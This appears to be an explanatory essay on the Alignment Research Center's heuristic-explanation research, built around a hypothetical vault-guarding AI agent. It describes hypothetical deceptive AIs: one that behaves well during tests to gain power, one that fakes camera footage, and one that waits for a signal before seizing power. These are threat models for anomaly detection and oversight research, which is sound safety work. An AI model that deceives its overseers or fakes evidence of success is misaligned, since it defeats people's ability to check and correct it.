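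Those thefts are also enough to explain how often both sensors report the diamond missing. If the sensors were independent, this would happen in about one of the million episodes. The agreement link works like the shared input *z*₂ in the small calculation. If both sensors always report correctly, their covariance equals the variance of the diamond's presence, 0.000999. Adding this to the 0.000001 from independence gives 0.001, or 1,000 episodes, as the owners observed.

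A wiring fault shared by both sensors would fit the readings just as well. In the predictor version, the owners can find out which explanation is right by examining the model's computation. If the agreement link is right, the computation contains a quantity that represents the diamond's presence and feeds both forecasts. In the agent version, this part of the chain lies outside the model, so the owners have to rely on what they know about the wiring.

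Each link is also a summary that a full explanation would have to break down further. "The agent bolts the door whenever a robber appears" is an observed regularity that nothing in the example has explained so far. A mechanistic explanation would trace the robber's image through the network's layers to the lock command, as covariance propagation traces a shared input. No one has done this for a realistic agent. Links outside the model are easier in one respect, because ARC allows researchers to learn facts about the world from samples. For example, they can learn how well a bolted door works by observing robbery attempts.

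The forgery link is in the table because the training distribution may include a small chance of tampering, and a complete explanation of why the diamond looks safe would give that link a correspondingly small share. The owners need to be able to separate it from the other links, which is far easier if the explanation is made of distinct parts.

The Alignment Research Center also considered defining "explanation" using causal scrubbing instead of heuristic arguments. Causal scrubbing is a method from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Researchers state a hypothesis about which parts of a network's computation matter for some behaviour and how. They then replace internal values with values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference, and check whether the behaviour stays the same. In the vault, a hypothesis might be that the agent's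 response depends on whether a robber is present but not on the robber's clothes. Researchers would replace the internal values that represent clothing with values from other episodes and see whether the agent still bolted the door. This test requires running the network, whereas a heuristic estimator works from the weights and a description of the inputs. The Center thought causal scrubbing could serve the same purpose in its plan and expected both approaches to face similar difficulties.

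## What the explanation must include and where it may stop

Some true summaries of the vault's chain of links would be useless to the owners. For example, "the agent is good at producing footage of a diamond" is true of the training episodes, but it would be just as true of an episode in which the agent lowered a screen in front of the camera.

### Specific enough to rule out a fake

The explanation must therefore be not only true but also dependent on the diamond staying in place, so that it would fail to account for a faked picture. ARC illustrates this with a theft that happens between two frames of video. Suppose the explanation is that successive frames match because light reflects from an arrangement of atoms that barely changes. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake so quickly that no frame shows the swap. The frames still match, but only because the robber studied the diamond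 and made something that reflects light in the same way. The atoms in front of the camera did change, so the explanation doesn't cover this episode.

If the diamond keeps appearing on camera because the same atoms are still on the pedestal, it seems fair to say that nobody has stolen it. ARC suspects that no robber could steal the diamond while this explanation still held. A vaguer explanation, such as "successive frames match because things in the vault rarely change their appearance", would miss a swap because it holds for both the diamond and a fake.

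ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets the same requirement for a model that often predicts a smiling face on camera. The model may be predicting how light will reflect off a person who is really there, or that somebody will tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. In Christiano's deliberately simplified case, a single neuron represents whether a person is in front of the camera. Researchers find the neuron and check by experiment that it leads to faces in the predicted footage when it is on, and that it tends to fire in situations where we would expect a person to be there.

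The explanation is then that signs of a person turn the neuron on, and the neuron produces the face. If the model predicts tampering, the neuron is off because nobody is there, but the model still forecasts a face. The face must come from another part of the computation, which the explanation doesn't cover.

The two checks alone can't establish that the neuron represents a person. A neuron that represents whether a face will be visible in the footage would also pass both, because visible faces and real people always occur together in a clean training set, but it would also be on during tampering. Christiano's conclusion holds only if the neuron captures the model's beliefs about people, and ARC regards finding such a neuron as the hard part of the explanation. Another sensor, such as a scale in the floor, might help. If the model also predicts the scale's reading, that prediction should depend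 on whether a person is there and is unlikely to rely on a neuron about the camera image.

Christiano doesn't expect real models to contain a "person neuron". The information might be spread over many neurons and show up only in a particular weighted combination of their activity, or it might depend on their activity in a more complicated way. Either way, researchers need to find the same information to explain the predicted face as to tell a real person from a faked one.

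ARC has since become stricter about what may enter an explanation. Its 2026 rule of thumb is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in a whole model or in its parts. For example, if a neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 8 are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, researchers may not assume that they are correlated in general. They must derive the connection from the weights. Under this rule, Christiano's two experiments could help researchers find the person neuron but could not serve as the explanation.

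Readers of ARC's original proposal also worried that the model's concepts may not match ours. A predictor might track a diamond-like concept that also covers certain excellent fakes. This would make no difference in the training set, but later an explanation that relies on "the diamond-like thing stayed in place" would apply to a fake. ARC replied that it was willing to assume the model's concepts were arbitrarily strange, but that it could not construct a concrete case in which the approach failed and suspected that none existed. It also granted that nobody could settle this without a satisfactory definition of a heuristic explanation.

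### Facts that the model simply learned

Even an explanation that includes the diamond has to stop somewhere. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama". One could trace this to the 2008 US election, then to the politics and economics of the time, and eventually to the Big Bang. But as Matolcsi points out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, nobody can hope to find all that history inside GPT-2. Inside the network, the explanation ends with the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the training text. Matolcsi calls this an empirical regularity, a fact that a model learned from data and that has no further explanation inside the model.

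The vault's owners can accept many facts of this kind without further explanation, such as that most robbers come at night. "The agent behaves well whenever we ask it to" is also a pattern in the record, but they can't accept it this way because it may have a further explanation inside the model. In Matolcsi's example, the AI wants power and pretends to be nice during tests to get it. An explanation that stops at the good behaviour would be the same for this AI as for an honest one.

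These two cases are easy to sort, but ARC needs a method that also sorts the cases in between. While Matolcsi worked there, ARC's researchers often put off their hardest questions until they had dealt with empirical regularities. Matolcsi came to think the project was most likely to fail on this point.

One commenter under the post replied that training already solves a similar problem. A language model doesn't have enough weights to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object, so training has to compress these facts into something more general. The model must also memorise "Obama", which no general theory would supply. The developers choose a loss, and training to reduce it determines which facts the model memorises and which it derives, without anyone writing a rule for this.

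The commenter hopes to have a loss for explanations that parallels the model's own training. A fact could then be taken as given in the explanation only where it had been taken as given in training. Deception would have to be explained, because a model that deceives on purpose reasons its way to its good behaviour. Another participant doubted this, mainly because the explanation would have to cover scheming even where scheming did not improve the model's performance.

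Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, first defended a more limited aim: a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought this was the best case for ARC's work, and that the framework would probably be useful for something even if the current plans changed. Matolcsi answered that a framework for arbitrary networks would still have to deal with empirical regularities, and asked for an example of a valuable goal that would not require this.

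After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application to alignment can avoid regularities, because any realistic model that might be misaligned will have learned from real data. The only possible exception they found was estimating the chance of an exactly defined catastrophe on exactly defined inputs. Hilton was not convinced by it, partly because the restriction would make the result less valuable, and partly because the model's behaviour on those inputs might still depend on regularities it learned elsewhere. He did not think regularities were a bigger challenge than heuristic explanations themselves, and expected them to become more concrete once ARC had a notion of explanation to work with. Even so, he now thought it was worth working on regularities and explanations in parallel to some extent.

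Exactly defined inputs are also hard to get. Nobody can write down by hand what robberies look like on camera, so the owners would have to train a second network to generate realistic episodes from random numbers. This generator is a program, so it would be a purely mathematical fact that the agent does well in, say, 99.9% of the generated episodes. But the generator would have learned from real footage, and its behaviour would need explaining too. A participant in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objected that this merely passes the problem on to another network.

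### Explaining all of the computation

ARC has since changed its position. In 2025 it still expected to treat some logical facts as regularities, such as the fact that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher explains that this was alarming because, if an explanation may take the value of a queen as a brute fact, it is hard to say why it may not also take "the model tells the truth" as one.

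ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC wants to derive that figure from the program and its opponent, more accurately than it could by playing a batch of games. ARC would then accept unexplained regularities only in data from an unknown source, such as the real world. The researcher sees this as an advantage because ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain part of a computational system by calling that part a regularity.

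ARC's 2025 plan already drew no clear line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. It relied on a score that would reflect how important each thing was to explain. ARC now prefers explanations that take the simplest possible facts about the training data as given and derive the model's behaviour from them. "'Obama' follows 'Barack'" is a good starting fact because a tiny set of the model's weights can represent it.

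"The model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" could also be a fact about the data, if the process that produced the training examples drew them at random and discarded every example on which this model would have misbehaved. But describing that process requires describing the model, so the supposed fact is about as complicated as the model itself. The researcher argues that no learning system would adopt such a hypothesis about its data.

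Some outputs have no explanation simpler than the outputs themselves, as when somebody trains a model to reproduce a table of random entries. The researcher expects models that do interesting internal work to be different, because they contain machinery for planning, memory and inference, and how that machinery behaves is a computational fact that an explanation can derive. Misalignment also requires such internal work, so the models that can't be explained more simply should not be the dangerous ones.

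This gives the owners a reason not to accept "it behaves well when asked" as the end of the explanation, which the 2025 plan did not clearly do. However, ARC has not tested the change and would first need to explain how neural networks behave in purely computational settings. The researcher acknowledges that the change makes the whole plan look much more ambitious and shifts the difficulty to its earlier steps.

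### Facts about the world outside

An agent's success can depend on outside factors other than the vault's door, cameras and robbers. Matolcsi considers an AI that runs code in a Python interpreter, searches the web and talks to people. A full explanation of why it does well on a set of tasks would have to include why the interpreter works, what is on the internet and what people are like.

While Matolcsi worked at ARC, the organisation concluded that the best it could hope for was an explanation that would "know as much as the model knows" about the outside world, meaning that it should contain whatever the model has learned. If the agent has learned that a certain spray blinds the cameras for ten seconds, the explanation must include that fact, or the agent could base a deception on it that the explanation would miss. The explanation can leave out the spray's chemistry if the agent has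 learned nothing about it.

ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the model, by watching training and adding each fact as the model learns it. In ARC's example, a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. People who don't know this might approve the refrigerators, but an estimate of the danger that includes the fact would reflect the harm. ARC doubts that anyone could recover all such facts from a finished model, because cryptographers have good reason to think that code can hide how a program works.

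Matolcsi never understood how this principle fits with the aim of explaining what really happens. Suppose the agent has learned that a bolted door stops every robber, when it really stops nine in ten. If 10,000 robbers come, an explanation limited to the agent's information predicts no thefts, but 1,000 of them get the diamond. It explains the success rate the agent would expect, which is higher than the real one. Such an explanation can also predict too little success. If a police patrol that the agent has never noticed scares off half the robbers before they reach the building, the explanation leaves out part of the real reason why the diamond is safe.

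Matolcsi adds that an AI may have no beliefs about why its actions work. According to Matolcsi, ARC agreed that it wanted to explain the real behaviour, which left the role of the model's knowledge unclear.

The 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* confirms that ARC aims to explain real success. The explanation will include facts about the environment, for example that a calculator gives accurate answers. ARC plans to learn these facts from data, in the flexible representations that machine learning already uses, and to score them by how well they predict intermediate quantities.

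ARC still has to choose which facts to learn. The reply proposes learning everything about the environment that is needed to predict the model's loss. The model learned about the world by reducing that loss, so the explanation should cover at least everything the model could have learned, and could include more. In the vault, the explanation would include both the patrol and the true strength of the door, because both affect how often the agent succeeds.

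ARC describes a small mathematical case that separates what researchers learn from data and what they calculate. Let *f* be a program whose inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean. Researchers have T sampled inputs and want the average output of *f*. They could run *f* on every sample and average the results, or they could use the samples only to estimate the mean of the inputs and then calculate the average of *f* over the bell curve with that mean. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T either way, but it is smaller for the calculation. For example, if *f* squares its input and the inputs have mean 1 and variance 1, the error is 6/T for plain averaging and, for large T, about 4/T for the calculation.

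The same division of labour would apply to the vault's links:

| Fact used in the explanation | May the explanation stop there? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robbers come in 1% of episodes | Yes | The owners can learn it by counting |
| A bolted door stops nine robbers in ten | Yes | The owners can learn it by watching robberies |
| The agent bolts the door when a robber appears | No | It depends on the agent's weights, so the explanation has to derive it |
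| The agent behaves well when asked | No | It depends on the agent's weights and could hide a deceptive plan |

Counting works for the door only if nobody is manipulating the count. ARC trusts samples except in cases of data poisoning, where somebody plants misleading examples in the data. A patient robber could do this by failing on purpose for a year, leaving the owners with a record of a door that always holds.

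### Steps that rely on somebody's goals

To predict a robber like that, the owners would have to consider what the robber wants. Matolcsi calls an explanation "teleological" when it relies on steps in which agents competently pursue their goals. ARC's 2022 post on anomaly detection used the word differently, to mean explaining a forecast by the predictor's training history.

People rely on goal-based steps all the time. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the shop employs fairly competent people whose job is to stack the shelves. A customer can predict this without knowing where the shop buys its food or how it gets there. Matolcsi sees no other way to explain events concisely in a world full of agents, and expects any formal explanation of the vault to contain goal-based steps.

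However, a single goal-based step could replace the whole explanation: "The agent's goal is to make the cameras show a diamond, and it is very competent, so the cameras show a diamond." This is equally true whether the agent bolts the door or lowers the screen, because it goes from the goal to the footage without involving the actual diamond. Suppose an honest guard and a forger would each produce good footage in 99.9% of episodes. The forger is then as likely as the guard to produce a picture of a safe diamond, so even a million such pictures would not help the owners tell which one they have.

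One possible rule would allow goal-based steps only in the part of the chain that leads up to the diamond. "The robber turned back because the robber didn't want to be caught" would be harmless, because the explanation would still have to show how this left the diamond untouched and how the untouched diamond led to what the cameras show. Matolcsi knew of no agreed rule about how many goal-based steps an explanation may contain. Matolcsi expected ARC to answer that the explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the AI has, but did not see how to put that into practice.

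Even the rule about the diamond would have a problem if the agent could delegate. Suppose the agent pays a security firm for footage of a diamond. The firm can guard the diamond or fake the footage, and "the firm is competent and wants to be paid" explains both. A better contract would pay for a guard at the door, so that the firm's goal was to protect the door rather than produce footage. But somebody has to check that the guard is there. If the agent relies on the firm's reports, the firm can earn its fee by writing good reports, and the owners have the same problem with the reports that they had with the footage.

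In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi calls it very dangerous to rely on goal-based steps in such cases, whether the agent hires people or designs a new AI. Someone who competently pursues an assigned goal may still use illegitimate means.

Goal-based steps also fit poorly with ARC's aims for mechanistic analysis. One of its researchers describes the aim as breaking a large, frightening object into pieces that are each harmless and can't coordinate towards a bad result. ARC warns that studying a network one neuron at a time isn't enough, because any deception would lie in how the neurons interact. A goal-based step treats an entire competent agent as one piece, and that piece could contain a complete plan for faking the footage.

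If the agent builds a new AI, the owners could in principle require an explanation of that AI's weights too, though somebody might have to follow its training from the start. They could not require a similar explanation of hired people.

The ARC researcher who replied in 2026 agrees with Matolcsi about the danger of an agent building another AI to guard the diamond. Neither the owners nor the agent will be sure the new AI is aligned, and an explanation based only on what the agent knew would not settle the question. ARC does not guarantee that an aligned AI will manage to align the systems it builds, or that it will handle its other challenges. ARC intends to develop alignment techniques that AI researchers can use, as it tries to do for human researchers. An explanation might therefore show that the agent delegated the job in good faith but leave open whether the diamond is still in the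 vault. To find out, the owners would also have to explain why the new guard's actions make the diamond look safe.

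## Measuring how good an explanation is

A program that builds explanations needs a score to choose between candidates. ARC argues that finding explanations becomes a search with an easily computed objective, given a formal definition of an explanation and a program that can check one. Scoring only accuracy would favor a list of all million recorded episodes, which would reproduce every picture of the diamond without explaining any of them, and scoring only brevity would favor an empty explanation.

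### Grading explanations by proofs

The proofs about the small network that finds the largest of several numbers gave researchers one way to measure both qualities. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 versions of this network from different random starting weights. Each receives four numbers between 0 and 63, and on average they find the largest 99.92% of the time. The researchers worked out how. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever has the most weight to its output. They turned this understanding into 102 strategies for proving that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Four of them show the pattern:

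| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat the smaller numbers as a group | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network. The second relies on how the computation splits into separate paths, and the third also relies on small numbers getting little weight. Shorter proofs therefore need more understanding, and they guarantee less because they leave more to worst-case assumptions.

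The last two proofs are about equally long, but one guarantees twice as much accuracy. It splits a quantity into an average and a small remainder, and applies the worst-case assumption only to the remainder. The researchers knew this would help because they had seen that some parts of the network barely vary. They also found that proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds on networks that matched the simplified account more closely. The relation was loose. In the type of proof where it was clearest, it accounted for 41% of the variation.

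*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. A program takes the weights and the explanation and computes a guaranteed bound. A tight bound indicates that the explanation is accurate, and a proof that needs little compute indicates that it is simple. Moving from the second proof in the table to the third cuts the compute by a factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points. The two grades are in different units, so a search program could not determine whether that was an improvement.

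### Surprise in bits

In June 2024, Hilton published a score that puts both qualities in the same unit. ARC calls it surprise accounting. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit and an event with a 99% chance carries about 0.0145. The score has two parts, and lower totals are better:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

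The first part counts the facts the explanation relies on that could easily have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation. The two parts correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The same eight inputs feed the top and bottom halves of the circuit. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final gate combines the two halves. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible input combinations.

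Without an explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so each TRUE costs 1 bit and the total is 256 bits.

The explanation starts with the final gate, which is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate with two unrelated random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now takes only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, to encode. All 256 take 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.

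We can next look at the NOT gates. Each possible position for a NOT gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one position has a NOT gate. In the other seven, both positions have one or neither does. Noticing this pattern takes 15 bits. Because of it, the two halves start with opposite signals. If we treat the AND and OR gates as random, the correlation between the halves shrinks by half at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. The final OR outputs FALSE only when both halves are FALSE, which happens slightly less often if they tend to disagree. Its chance of outputting TRUE therefore rises from 0.75 to 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits unexplained.

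Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing these seven pairs adds 7 bits to the explanation. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and nothing remains to explain.

| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
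| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates took 15 bits to describe and saved barely more than that, but the last step depends on it. A search that kept only large improvements would have discarded the pattern and missed the full explanation.

An explanation better than the 23-bit one is unlikely to exist, because of how Hilton made the circuit. He chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form and joined the halves with an OR gate. Copying fixed 22 yes/no settings (seven gate types and 15 places for a NOT gate), and the final OR fixed one more, making 23 in total. ARC proposes a general test based on this comparison. If the total surprise equals the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better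 explanation.

If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list itself is an acceptable explanation under this score unless another explanation has a lower total. Similarly, the best explanation of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, may be that its output looks random.

A reader asked how the score could help when nobody has checked every input. Hilton replied that researchers could start from a sample. If they knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and it would show them that the circuit outputs TRUE on all inputs. Similarly, the vault's owners would like to use an explanation of recorded episodes to draw conclusions about new ones.

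Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a principle statisticians use to choose the model that gives the shortest description of a dataset, counting both the model and its errors. Hilton considers the basic idea the same but the purpose different. Given the circuit's 256 results, minimum description length would lead to a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, whereas the aim of surprise accounting is to explain why the existing circuit, with all its gates, always outputs TRUE.

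An automated search could start with a general-purpose explanation with many adjustable settings, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of places in the circuit. ARC's program would then adjust these settings to reduce total surprise, much as training reduces a network's loss.

### The score on a trained network

It is harder to tell when an explanation of a neural network is complete, because nobody can look up how many yes/no settings training fixed in the network. ARC's *AlgZoo* defines a full understanding of a model as an estimate of its performance whose total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

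One of its examples is a network with ten weights that picks the smaller of two random numbers. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The inputs fall into six regions, and within each region the network compares the two numbers after multiplying each by a fixed coefficient. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger, while in the other two the coefficients have to be almost equal.

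| What the researchers checked | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to within one part in 2,048 in each of two regions | 22 |

The calculation gives almost exactly the observed error rate, so the total is about 40 bits. Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal for the network to work, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

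The same method would fail on a much deeper network because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Checking them all would take far more bits than the weights contain, but the optimisation can't exceed the size of the weights. A region-by-region check could therefore be correct without counting as a full understanding. For practical work, ARC now mostly grades an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computing, which lets it compare the estimate with random sampling.

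### A cheap explanation of the vault

No one has calculated such a score for a vault agent, but invented numbers show a difficulty. Suppose the cameras show the diamond in each of 1,000 episodes. If each picture has a probability of 0.5, their total surprise is 1,000 bits. Suppose also that a mechanism takes 60 bits to specify: the agent bolts the door, the diamond stays on its pedestal, and light from it reaches the cameras. If this mechanism gives each picture a probability of 0.99, the total surprise falls to 1,000 × log₂(1/0.99), or 14.5 bits.

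| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The bolted door, the diamond and the light | 60 | 14.5 | 74.5 |
| "The agent wants this picture and is good at getting it" | 10 | 14.5 | 24.5 |

The goal-based step scores 50 bits better, although it would fit a forger equally well. Recording more episodes would not change the gap, because the remaining surprise would grow by the same amount for both explanations.

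Failures could make the mechanism the better explanation. Suppose the diamond is missing from ten of the 1,000 pictures, always during a power cut. If the goal-based statement still gives every episode a 99% chance of a good picture, describing the results takes about 81 bits on top of the statement's own 10, for a total of 91. If the 60-bit mechanism includes an electric lock and predicts each result with a probability of 0.999, the results take only 1.4 more bits, for a total of 61.4. But somebody could add "except during power cuts" to the goal-based statement. If that added ten bits and made its predictions as accurate as the mechanism's, its total would be 21.4 bits, which is again lower than the mechanism's.

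One reply draws on ARC's rule that a mechanistic estimate must come from the model's structure. "The agent wants this picture" doesn't show how to derive a probability of 0.99 from the weights, since that figure came from the record. An estimator that accepted only deductions from the weights would stay at even odds, and the statement would total 1,010 bits. To lower that total, supporters of the statement would have to find what in the weights makes the agent pursue the picture and succeed, and add the bits needed to state each fact they used.

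This rules out the bare statement but leaves much undefined. ARC acknowledged in 2026 that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The boundary between an explanation and the estimator that uses it is also unsettled. If the estimator had a built-in option to copy the observed success rate, an explanation could take only one bit to select that option and seem to explain everything. ARC excludes this option by banning the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones, but the ban does not settle how much other knowledge the estimator may contain without counting toward the explanation's length.

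Even an estimate derived from the agent's weights may not depend on what happens to the diamond. Suppose the weights contain a search through thousands of plans for the one with the best predicted footage. Someone could derive the estimate by showing that this search nearly always finds a plan that makes the diamond look safe on camera, without considering what happens to the diamond. This argument could score well, but it would apply to both the lock plan and the screen plan.

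### What else the system could have been

Every bit count in these examples depends on what we think the system could have been instead. One reader asked why noticing the final OR gate takes only 1 bit, when the explanation also has to specify which gate that is. Picking one of the circuit's 15 AND and OR gates would take about 3.9 more bits. Hilton answered that the 1-bit figure assumes a reference class, an imagined collection of circuits from which the real one is drawn at random. In this class, each two-input gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire into such a gate may or may not have a NOT.

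A different class can change the ranking. Suppose only one wire in ten had a NOT gate. Two matching places would then agree 82% of the time and differ 18% of the time, so noticing seven agreements and eight differences would take about 22 bits instead of 15. With the other figures unchanged, the explanation that includes the NOT gates would rise to about 114 bits and rank below the one that mentions only the final OR. The complete explanation would rise to about 30 bits, but its lead is large enough that it would still rank first.

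The 50-bit advantage in the vault might depend on which class of systems we consider. Assigning ten bits to the goal-based statement assumes that about one system in a thousand (2¹⁰) fits it. That might be reasonable if the class contained only highly capable agents that differ in what they want. It isn't reasonable for networks with random weights, because far fewer than one in a thousand of them would want a picture of a diamond and be able to get it. In that class the goal-based statement would need far more bits, but so would the mechanism with the bolted door, since it also requires a capable agent. Without a rule for choosing the class, we can't say which explanation is better.

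Hilton said this choice is arbitrary, which is an obstacle to making surprise accounting exact. He wants to allow explanations that use different reference classes, combine several, or rely on subjective ones that don't correspond to any precise probability distribution. ARC was preparing a paper on these questions when he replied, but he said the core issue remained unresolved.

ARC's best guess in 2026 is that ideas about compression will help describe structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string scores very high on this measure, even though "it's random" describes everything important about it. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. Similarly, a very unusual collection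 of weights could be a typical draw from some other distribution, and the explanation would include a description of that distribution.

This would let researchers penalize an explanation for its choice of reference class, instead of leaving that choice unrestricted. However, no program can calculate either measure in general, so ARC is considering versions that limit how long the programs may run. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, which could easily account for a difference of 50 bits. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of pointing out structure to an estimator in this way.

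## Deciding where explanation effort goes

A program has to find explanations before a score can rank them, and the search takes computing power. ARC's 2025 plan gave the search a fixed budget, set as a share of the computing power used to train the model. Researchers call this kind of extra expense an alignment tax. Matolcsi writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC hoped the percentage would be small enough to be affordable. ARC has also considered a tax of 100%, where explaining a model takes as much computing power as training it, and called that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

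Neither budget would cover everything a large model does. An agent that guards a vault may also be able to translate poetry, which its owners don't need explained. ARC calls deciding which parts of a model's behaviour the budget goes to "capacity allocation". Matolcsi thinks that explaining anything interesting requires solving this problem, and that nobody knows how to solve it.

### What a limited search finds first

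ARC's plan used the score to judge what mattered, so an automatic search would add whatever pieces improved the score. The search would start with the pieces that were easiest to explain or that improved the score the most, and it would stop when the budget ran out. ARC hoped that by then the search would have explained every part of the behaviour that could hide deception.

Where explanation effort goes depends heavily on what the score rewards. As an invented example, suppose the budget is 100 units of effort and the search can choose among four pieces.

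| Piece to explain | Effort | Gain if the score rewards predicting text | Gain if the score rewards success on camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model completes common phrases | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| How two facts about physics are connected | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| How the model recognises a robber | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| How the model chooses a defence | 50 | 10 | 50 |

If the score rewards predicting text, the search explains the phrases and the physics, which uses up the whole budget before it reaches the robber. If the score rewards success on camera, the search explains the robber and the defence, with 20 units of the budget left.

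The physics in the table is based on an example of Matolcsi's. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts in its decisions, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A score that follows those standards would therefore reward a search that rederives Newton's theory, even though the model never learned it.

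This would break the link between the effort needed to explain a model and the effort needed to train it. ARC hopes to keep the two in proportion because the search only has to recover what training put into the weights. The model did not discover gravity during training, so nothing limits how much effort the search might put into discovering it. The search could use up its budget before reaching anything to do with deception, an outcome Matolcsi calls catastrophic.

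Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate how the model thinks from what it knows about the world, so simplifying the search by explaining only the thinking may not work. Some of the knowledge also needs explaining. If an AI is waiting for a particular signal before it seizes power, for example, researchers would want to know how often it expects that signal to appear. The model's thinking will also contain puzzles. People have many habits whose causes they don't know, and Matolcsi expects the same of AI systems. A search rewarded for solving all these puzzles could run out of budget as easily as one that rederived gravity.

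The score would therefore have to reward explaining only what the AI understands. Matolcsi worries that this idea treats the AI too much like a person and may be meaningless. At the time, ARC was studying small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. It makes little sense to ask what such a network understands, so this work didn't help with writing the score.

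### The case for asking about the cameras

One proposal is to direct the search by asking why the agent's actions usually lead to the cameras showing a safe diamond. Pieces of the explanation would count only if they help answer that question. Matolcsi very tentatively suggests this question and the question of why a catastrophe detector never fires, writing that "These are objectives we can maybe use for capacity allocation", but that ARC would first have to figure out how to use them this way.

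The owners can ask why the agent's actions make the diamond look safe on camera using only what they can observe, which is the footage and how often it shows a diamond. They don't have to define deception or know which parts of the network are dangerous.

They can also use the question to decide what matters: a piece deserves effort if leaving it out makes the estimated rate of safe pictures wrong. In the invented record of a million episodes, leaving out that the agent bolts the door when a robber appears raised the estimated number of thefts from 1,000 to 9,910, while leaving out the agent's knowledge of poetry would not change the estimate.

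*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives a similar reason for starting from good performance. A simple way to catch unusual behaviour is to record a model's internal values on ordinary inputs and flag any input that produces unusual ones. But this treats every direction of variation as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. The talk proposes first explaining why the model performs so well on a set of data, then watching only the features that the explanation uses. One such feature might be the product of three internal values, and checking each value separately could miss an unusual product.

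The owners will later need to know why the agent's actions normally make the diamond look safe on camera, because anomaly detection, as the Alignment Research Center outlined it, checks whether the diamond in a new picture looks safe for the same reason. Even a good explanation of some other behaviour would give them nothing to compare the new picture with.

The explanation can leave out the agent's ability to fake a picture, since that ability produced none of the pictures in the clean training set. This omission helps anomaly detection, which looks for pictures that the explanation does not cover. However, it makes it harder for owners to estimate how likely the agent is to tamper in future, because their estimate would depend on the ability that was left out.

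The camera question narrows which subjects the search looks into, but it doesn't set how deeply the search should explain each one, so it also doesn't fully solve the problem of the apples and the Moon. Suppose the agent stops some robbers by dropping a heavy gate, and others by waiting for high tide to flood a tunnel under the building. Both tricks help keep the diamond on camera, and gravity explains both falling gates and tides. A search that earned credit for connecting them would again start rederiving Newton's law of gravity.

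Another difficulty is that if the owners want an explanation that leads to the right success rate, the explanation could just contain the figure 0.999. ARC ran into this problem when it tried to state exactly what a good explanation of a network should achieve. Its solution was to require that one explanation help with many questions.

ARC splits the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The explanation π has to be ready before anyone picks *c*. The estimator G then has to estimate the network's average output in that context, and across random contexts it must do at least as well as sampling:

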